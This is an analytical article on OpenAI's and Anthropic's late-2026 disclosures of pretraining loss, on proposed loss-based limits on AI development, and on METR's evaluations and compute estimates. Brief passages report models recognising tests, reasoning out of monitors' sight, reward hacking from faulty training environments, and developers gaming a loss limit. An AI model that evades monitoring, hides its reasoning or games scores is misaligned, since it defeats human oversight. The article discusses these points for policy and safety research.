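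## OpenAI's loss figures of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Until then, outsiders had judged the company's pretraining from benchmark scores, prices and chip counts. The figures appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits to how far they reduce loss.

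### The values and their unit

OpenAI measured every model on the same text, which the Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's code kept out of training. Pachocki states three loss values in the essay and plots the whole series. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives several more values.

| OpenAI model | Released | Loss per token |
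|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| A later model that Pachocki does not name | Not given | about 0.76 |

Pachocki treats log-perplexity and loss as equivalent but does not give the base of the logarithm. Developers normally use natural logarithms, which would make the unit nats. OpenAI's 2023 plot of GPT-4's loss supports this reading, because it shows GPT-4 a little above 1 bit per word. A loss of 0.91 nats is 1.31 bits, which fits the plot, whereas a loss of 0.91 bits would be below 1. The check isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have changed its test text since 2023.

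In nats, the highest and lowest losses in the table convert to perplexity as follows:

- GPT-3.5: e^0.99 = 2.69
- the later model: e^0.76 = 2.14

The typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 37 to 47 percent.

The series plots each model's final loss against time. OpenAI published no training curves or compute figures with it. The 2023 plot gave compute as a fraction of GPT-4's and the 2026 plot gives dates instead, so neither shows how many operations were used to train any model.

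### Why OpenAI published them

In 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time said competition was the main reason for secrecy about GPT-4. Pachocki accepts that the new figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

Commentators disagreed about how much OpenAI had given up by publishing the figures. The newsletter thezvi thanked the company for publishing them despite a real disadvantage to itself, and quoted Nathan Calvin's view that the numbers can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. OpenAI does seem to have given up little. A competitor learns that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, but not how OpenAI achieved the improvement, and it can't compare its own model's loss with OpenAI's figures without OpenAI's test text.

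Pachocki bases his case for loss as a measure on the idea that pretraining creates most of a model's underlying ability, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning draw it out. As loss fell, models gained abilities that nobody had planned for. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason productively in steps, and the model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were of little use by GPT-4, but loss remained usable throughout.

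Pachocki thinks that if a model can suddenly produce many mathematical results, it might do the same for pretraining methods, and that this could happen as soon as 2027. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, described the resulting loop in a post that thezvi reproduces, writing that clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring as well, but probably not fast enough to make the full speed-up in pretraining safe.

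OpenAI wants developers to commit to limits based on loss and other measurements. Each limit would hold until people reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that are harder to audit and more aware that they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack one another's safety arguments, before first using them. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site.

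The window from 0.68 to 0.70 includes ln 2, or 0.693, where perplexity is 2 and each token carries one bit of uncertainty, but there is no mathematical reason for that value to be a threshold for ability. As Pachocki acknowledges, the link between particular losses and abilities is known only in hindsight. thezvi also doubts that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against abilities that no one can predict.

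### Four weaknesses and an unknown floor

Pachocki names four problems with loss as a shared measure:

- Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. He believes they could find ways to compare base models if they made transparency a goal.
- Loss doesn't correspond to a task that anyone cares about. Its usefulness depends on new abilities continuing to appear as it falls.
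- Progress outside pretraining doesn't show up in it. For example, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, although o3 is much more capable.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, because nobody knows how unpredictable the text is. As models approach that floor, loss will fall more slowly and each small gain will mean a larger increase in ability.

The floor makes it hard to say how much progress a given fall in loss represents. Under the power law L = a + b × C^(−c), where a is the floor, moving from a loss L₁ to a lower loss L₂ multiplies effective compute by

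[(L₁ − a) ÷ (L₂ − a)]^(1/c)

The table uses this formula with c = 0.18, the exponent from the refitted Chinchilla law. That value comes from different text and models, so the results are only illustrative.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 39 times | 14 times |

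If the floor were 0.7, Pachocki's whole window would be unreachable. Developers who agreed to stop at 0.70 would therefore not know whether they were one modest training run or several generations away from the limit.

Outsiders have estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 3 to 12 times GPT-4's. Its published loss was only 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, which corresponds to 1.6 times the effective compute if the loss floor is 0.5. OpenAI seems to have gained much less from that run than a scaling law would predict, which would explain why the estimate based on benchmark scores was so far below the one based on chips and dates.

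### METR's two-segment fit

Two days after the essay, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published METR's analysis of the 13 losses. They plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They showed an internal OpenAI model on the plot but left it out of the fit.

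The difference between the two rates matters for any limit, because loss would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the later rate and in nearly three years at the earlier one.

The ratio of seven depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, and even four would be a large change. The first line also smooths over an uneven record. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure almost three years later, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

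Standard scaling laws predict the opposite of an acceleration. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so each fall is smaller than the last. Suppose the floor is 0.5, loss starts at 0.91 and effective compute grows tenfold a year:

| Year | Loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.91 | |
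| 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

To keep loss falling at a constant rate, a developer has to increase effective compute faster and faster. The annual fall in loss is

c × g × (L − a)

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute. With the same floor and exponent, a fall of 0.022 a year at a loss of 0.90 needs effective compute to grow about 1.4 times a year. A fall of 0.156 a year at a loss of 0.82 needs about 15 times a year. Moving the floor to 0.3 changes the two figures to 1.2 and 5.

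A jump of that size could come from larger training runs, better methods, or both, and AI could have contributed to the methods. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. It also says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI gives no numbers with this account, and no one outside the company has seen the training records.

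METR also discusses what further data would help interpret the figures. The training compute of each of the 13 models would help most, because it would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. The dates of the training runs would also help. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about six months before releasing it. If the company now releases models sooner after training, the time between the release dates of an old model and a new one is shorter than the time between their training runs, which makes the fall in loss look steeper than it was.

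### A backlog of delayed work

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, according to gw. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to METR's breakpoint. After solving its pretraining problems, OpenAI could have applied two years of ordinary improvements together and then used the computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime.

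gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves enough time for one or more larger runs after the first success. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The calculation from the scaling law supports gw's explanation. Growth of 1.4 times a year before 2026 is surprisingly slow, given that Epoch AI had estimated a threefold yearly gain from better methods alone. At the time, OpenAI was training smaller models such as GPT-4o and, by Epoch AI's account, moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning for GPT-5.

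The pace looks slower over the whole period. Between GPT-4's release and November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year. Assuming a floor of 0.5, effective compute grew about 13 times in three years and eight months, or twofold a year. Average growth would exceed the threefold yearly gain from methods alone only if the floor were above about 0.62. On these figures, OpenAI may have caught up with its own earlier trend in 2026.

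If the backlog explanation is right, the rate of improvement should drop once OpenAI has used up the delayed gains, and its 2027 models should fall short of 0.156 a year. If AI is increasingly speeding up pretraining research, the rate should hold or rise. Both explanations could also be true, because a company that cleared a backlog with AI's help would see both effects at once.

### The tokenizer and the test text

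OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000. That change alone could have raised the loss per token. If the new tokenizer produces 5 percent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code (an assumed figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 with the old tokenizer. The models would then have improved after GPT-4 despite the apparent plateau.

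Correcting for this would make the earlier line steeper, perhaps by 0.01 to 0.02 a year, and lower METR's ratio to about four or five. The break would remain, because the tokenizer changed in 2024 and the acceleration came in 2026. Explaining the later figures this way would require a second, unreported change. The correction would also raise GPT-4.5's effective compute from 1.6 times GPT-4's to 3.2 times, still short of the 12 times implied by chips and dates.

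The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and says OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. A small sample matters less here than it would if the models were tested on different texts, because every model was tested on the same passages and an unusually hard or easy selection shifts all the losses together. The selection can still distort the trend if newer models have an advantage on that kind of text.

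Such an advantage is plausible because OpenAI's programmers use outside software libraries, and a model trained on web pages from 2026 will know recent libraries better than one trained in 2022. If the snapshot is recent, part of the fall in loss reflects newer training data rather than a better method. OpenAI could check this by measuring all 13 models on a second set of texts, such as books or news from several years.

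The data also cover only thirteen models over four years. Few of them are on the steep part of the curve, and some of the earlier ones may not be independent. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which suggests that they share a base model. A handful of models from one company can establish that loss fell faster in 2026, but there are too few to estimate the new rate precisely.

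### Why benchmark scores show no break

Base models' benchmark scores did not show the jump one would expect if the models had improved so suddenly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index, the ECI, has risen linearly since September 2024, and METR's index, the MCI, shows no break in early 2026 either.

Techkoll reports that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. A model that uses extra tokens better can score higher while its base model's loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so this skill can raise scores on both. The researchers believe the balance between the two factors has varied among OpenAI's models over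 time.

This would account for 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's scores rose quickly and its loss was nearly flat. Because the indices kept rising steadily in 2026, it also requires assuming that gains from using more tokens slowed just as gains from pretraining arrived. OpenAI might have caused this coincidence by moving chips and researchers from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but METR's note is only a hypothesis. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports, and they do not necessarily represent METR's views.

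nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024), points to the timing of the reasoning models. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced them, and kept to a roughly straight line afterwards. Since OpenAI then led the field, its speed-up became the whole industry's. On this account the benchmark record does contain a break for OpenAI, but it came more than a year before the break in loss and had a different cause.

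The industry-wide line also follows whichever model is best at the time, so faster improvement at OpenAI would not affect it while another developer led. It is fairer to compare OpenAI's losses with the ECI scores of OpenAI's own models. Kaplan makes this kind of comparison in Anthropic's reply.

### Microsoft's figure on the same test

Microsoft was the first other company to respond with a loss figure. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, and placed it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Microsoft used OpenAI's test and tokenizer, this is the only direct comparison of loss between the two companies' models.

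It depends on Microsoft's unusual relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft is a shareholder and holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Other developers have neither OpenAI's code nor a reason to adopt its tokenizer. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case.

Microsoft had also disclosed something that OpenAI withheld. In October it announced a model called MAI-Base-2, almost certainly the same one, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. Exame reports that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days in August and September. Each processor peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at a utilisation of 0.4 the run would have used

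16,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.28 million × 0.4 = 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Dividing by 6 × 80 billion gives 110 trillion training tokens, which seems high because it is more than three times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. If Microsoft also trained on 33 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a utilisation of only 12 percent. Utilisation that low is possible for a model this large because its chips spend much of their time exchanging data. A range of 1.6 to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers both assumptions.

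MAI-2 Base is the only model with both a published loss on OpenAI's current test and enough hardware detail to estimate its compute. It used an estimated 0.7 to 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, though both ends of that range are approximate. GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 on an older tokenizer. Better methods must account for much of Microsoft's lower loss. The size of that gain depends on the loss floor, so this comparison is not enough to estimate compute from OpenAI's other losses.

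Microsoft separately claims that pretraining the model was 4 to 12 times more efficient in FLOP than pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. The threefold spread resembles the variation in Magic's comparison with the same DeepSeek model, where the advantage changed with the subject of the test text. Both companies were assessing their own products.

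### Bits per byte and a common test

Suleyman suggested that developers might need to report bits per byte instead of perplexity, because most of them use different tokenizers. He also said that they would need different test sets, and committed Microsoft to reporting its progress on a common one.

Microsoft's loss figure of 0.819 nats per token equals 1.18 bits per token. Converting this to bits per byte requires the average number of bytes per token in OpenAI's code, which OpenAI has not published. The result would be 0.30 bits per byte if the average is 4 and 0.39 if it is 3. Publishing the average would reveal nothing about OpenAI's models, and publishing it for both tokenizers would let readers correct the 13 losses for the change of tokenizer.

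Reporting the result in bits per byte would not make it comparable with losses on other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.202 on Magic's private code, but this doesn't show that it predicts code better than MAI-2 Base, because Magic's code may be more repetitive. Bits per byte also retains a smaller bias from the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo showed. Only testing models on the same text removes the larger problem of differences between texts. That text must stay out of every developer's training data, which becomes harder to guarantee as more companies hold copies of it.

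Developers could start by publishing loss figures that aren't comparable between companies. thezvi argues that comparability isn't needed at first, since the trend across one company's successive models matters most. A private test text is enough to show that trend if the developer keeps the text fixed and reports any change of tokenizer. METR's Ajeya Cotra also hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI.

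### Google, Meta and xAI

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) named only OpenAI and Anthropic as having shared such measurements as of 6 December. It leaves out Microsoft, so its omission of Google, Meta and xAI is only weak evidence that they had published nothing. thezvi called on Google by name to release its scores.

Google DeepMind researchers argue that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. A model can predict text well because it reproduces common errors as readily as facts. This objection applies to using loss as a measure of quality, but not to Pachocki's proposal, which is meant to warn that new abilities may be near.

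Outsiders can test Meta's downloadable base models themselves, but they depend on Google and xAI to test their own closed models or let an evaluator do it.

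## Anthropic's loss curve and compute statement of December 2026

Anthropic let an outside evaluator, METR, see its training records a month before it published any loss figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was based on an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 4 December, Anthropic published its loss trend and an upper limit on the training compute of most of its recent models.

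### What METR saw and what it could publish

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data. It included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in many areas, past gains in efficiency, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and about 15 staff interviews. In a few cases Anthropic considered information too sensitive to hand over.

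METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, gave a fuller defence, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is stronger for training methods,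 which a rival could copy, than for overall figures such as loss and compute, some of which Anthropic released a month later.

Anthropic's scores on AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR could still publish that it was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused this speedup.

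The finding concerns the growth of compute, not its level. Suppose half of the earlier yearly gain came from more compute and half from better methods. If compute kept contributing the same amount while the total rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate, the contribution from methods must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 times the earlier total, nearly threefold. Outsiders can't replace the assumed half with the actual share because the compute series is not public.

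Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the METR team and notes that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free access to their models. thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the study and urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

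### Anthropic's loss trend

On 4 December, Kaplan answered OpenAI's essay with Anthropic's loss trend, measured on Anthropic's code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists many of the values and AECI scores.

| Claude model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | Not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | Not given |
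| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | Not given |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
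| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. The three unreleased models are probably the ones METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October.

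Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but Anthropic may be using a different unit. If a token averages three to four bytes, OpenAI's loss of 0.76 nats per token converts to between 0.27 and 0.37 bits per byte. That is close to Anthropic's range. Anthropic's code may also be more predictable. Readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two trends, but not how well the models predict code.

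Both companies' losses fell faster in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year, twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the November model. If the second period starts with Fable 5.1 in August instead, the rate is 0.092 a year, or four and a half times the earlier rate. METR's corresponding range for OpenAI was four to ten times. Anthropic's speedup looks smaller, but its size depends heavily on which model marks the start of the second period.

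The AECI scores allow a rough check of METR's main finding. They rose at about 16 points a year between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and at about 39 points a year between Fable 5 and the November model. The second rate is 2.5 times the first, which is within METR's interval. However, the second period is only five months long and ends with an unreleased model, which Anthropic would normally improve before release.

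### Reinforcement learning does not show up in loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. His best-supported objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. The three Sonnet models show this. Their losses agree to three decimal places, which suggests that Anthropic built them on the same base model or very similar ones. Later training added 10.5 points in eight months, slightly faster than the 14 points a year by which the industry's best score was rising.

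OpenAI's models show the same effect. IT之家 reports the AECI scores that Anthropic assigned to four of them, and Epoch AI publishes its own scores for three of these.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI (Anthropic) | ECI (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Not given |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Anthropic was scoring a competitor's models, but its figures are within two points of Epoch AI's. o3 was clearly stronger than GPT-4.5 on both indexes, but a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

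This rules out loss as the only measure. Pachocki had already conceded that, and OpenAI also proposed limits based on other measurements. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight to give loss.

Loss was a much better guide to the ranking of Anthropic's 2026 models. In order of falling loss, the seven models from Fable 5 onwards have rising AECI scores, except that the August internal model scored 1.6 points less than Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. These models all came after Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, so they probably differ less in their later training than GPT-4o and o3 do. Loss is a reasonable guide to how a developer's successive models compare while its later training changes little, but a poor one when the developer introduces a new kind of training.

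### Developers could raise their loss on purpose

Kaplan also argues that a limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse, and that doing so would cost them almost nothing. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. 凤凰网 relates several ways in which it could happen:

- changing how the training software shrinks its parameter updates at the end of pretraining
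- adding other goals to next-token prediction, or replacing it with a method such as text diffusion, which does not produce a comparable loss
- leaving the test text in a format that differs from the training data

None of these has to weaken the finished model, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer loses no sales by reporting a high one. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result, and an auditor could catch that misreporting more easily.

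A developer could hide progress by raising its measured loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments showed that a model's loss stays higher until its update schedule ends, and DeepSeek had to adjust its training because of a formatting effect. Assuming a floor of 0.5 and the refitted Chinchilla exponent, lowering the loss from 0.70 to 0.69 takes about a third more effective compute, so raising the measured loss by only 0.01 could hide that much progress.

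Kaplan's contrast with capability scores is less convincing. 凤凰网 warns that the scores are not strictly comparable because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them. A developer could also report a low score by testing its model with little reasoning time, without selling a worse model. Both measures need someone independent to run the test or inspect how the developer ran it. An evaluator with access to the training records could also see whether the developer had altered the update schedule.

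### A limit on pretraining could lead to more reinforcement learning

Kaplan's remaining objection is that he expects developers to respond to a limit by using smaller, cheaper base models and much more reinforcement learning. He thinks they might also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not count it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI already made a similar switch with GPT-5.

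Kaplan considers that route more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. A scoring error in even one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want, and more intensive training reinforces this behavior. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

His evidence is a set of automated misalignment scores for four models that went through later training together. Lower scores are better.

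| Claude model, smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The largest model scores 16 percent lower than the smallest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

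The comparison also doesn't test the main question, because it varies the size of the base model, while his prediction is about doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller one. A direct test would train copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each copy.

Pachocki worries that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra somewhat less readable, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier Claude models. Kaplan accepts that models are doing more unwritten reasoning, but says developers can make the monitoring models stronger at the same pace. He considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a measurement comparing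 the two risks.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models. Developers would also wait some days after training a new model before using it to build its successor.

### Most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP

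Kaplan's post and a statement from McCandlish on the same day also dealt with compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. He acknowledged that disclosing this puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the subject too important to keep secret, partly because several US laws use the same number as a threshold.

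Kaplan says that better training methods have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so loss is now a much better indicator of a model's ability than total compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. This is consistent with METR's finding about growth in compute, but METR's public report doesn't include a compute level that could be used to check the limit.

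### Estimates that the statement contradicts

The statement conflicts most clearly with an estimate by Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), who had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its Opus 4 series. He now thinks the 2026 models in that series are probably under the limit, which would make his figure at least three times too high.

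Nesov then revised his guess. His assumptions reproduce both totals when put into the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token:

| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

About half of the fourfold reduction comes from fewer tokens per parameter and half from a smaller model. Model size counts twice because it affects both the compute per token and the number of tokens.

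He had estimated the model's size from Anthropic's cost of running it, which he inferred from the company's profit margins. He had assumed that Anthropic's chips reach 60 to 70 percent of their peak when serving users, but now guesses about 40 percent. At lower utilisation, each token takes more chip time, so the same cost implies a smaller model. He also now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the number of operations the same chips can do.

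Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's limit, so the revised estimate does not independently confirm it. The estimate does show that plausible changes to a few inputs are enough to remove the conflict.

Estimates for the largest models may still be consistent with the statement. One outside guess puts Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the limit, and Nesov's calculations for Fable 5 use 3 × 10²⁶, three times the limit, but both models could belong to the minority that exceeded it. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, does not conflict with the statement, because Anthropic released that model in 2025.

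### Why outside estimates were too high

One source of error is the assumption that compute grows on trend. The guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos is roughly what the long-run trend predicts. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, compute would have to grow by a factor of 3.5 a year to reach 10²⁷ by April 2026. If a leading model at that date used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, compute grew by a factor of less than 1.7 a year. GPT-5 was probably already below the trend in 2025.

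Anthropic's total spending is also a poor guide to its training compute. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian business report, puts Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Serving paying users took 27 percent, and the other 73 percent, about $6.5 billion, went to training, research, serving free users and other purposes.

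If Anthropic had spent all of that on H100 chips at $2 an hour and a utilisation of 0.4, it would have bought about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At those rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 2 percent of the total, and a run of 10²⁷ would cost $1.4 billion, or 22 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since Anthropic also uses other chips. But the budget would allow a run of either size, so an outsider must guess what share of it went to one run.

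Prices mislead in a different way. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, lists $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices roughly follow size, so Opus was probably the larger model. If it had five times as many active parameters as Sonnet, it would have used five times as much training compute with the same number of tokens, or 25 times as much with the same number of tokens per parameter. A reader of the price list would expect Opus to have had a much larger training run and a better base model.

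The loss trend contradicts the second expectation. Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295, and the cheaper Sonnet, released four months later, had a loss of 0.279. Sonnet's lower loss could have come from more training tokens, better data or a better design, and readers can't tell which from the price.

Some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability may also come from a larger model, as some of GPT-4o's probably does. Understanding AI quotes SemiAnalysis's account that Anthropic trained a Claude 3.5 Opus and, instead of releasing it, used it to write training text and judge answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, an estimate based on Sonnet's benchmark scores would attribute part of the larger model's compute to the Sonnet run.

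Even without such help, Epoch AI's benchmark method would overestimate the compute used to train Claude if Anthropic's methods are unusually good. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though McCandlish concedes that the company can't see their data.

### What Anthropic left open

An upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is consistent with a training run of either 10²⁵ or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Without exact figures, outsiders cannot place Claude models on a scaling curve or measure how efficient Anthropic's methods are.

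Anthropic also did not name the models. "Most" refers to the number of releases, so a small model such as Haiku counts the same as a flagship. At least some frontier models must be under the limit, but Nesov thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 may be above it.

The names matter for proposals to slow AI development through international agreements to monitor large collections of chips. backslashN, who started the thread, fears that developers can now train dangerous models with too little compute for such monitoring to detect. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

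It is also unclear which operations the limit covers. backslashN reports that McCandlish later clarified on X that it includes reinforcement learning. If so, pretraining alone used less. If a model's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining, pretraining took under 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for pretraining was more than six times too high. The clarification does not settle whether Anthropic counts failed runs or compute used by other models to write training text.

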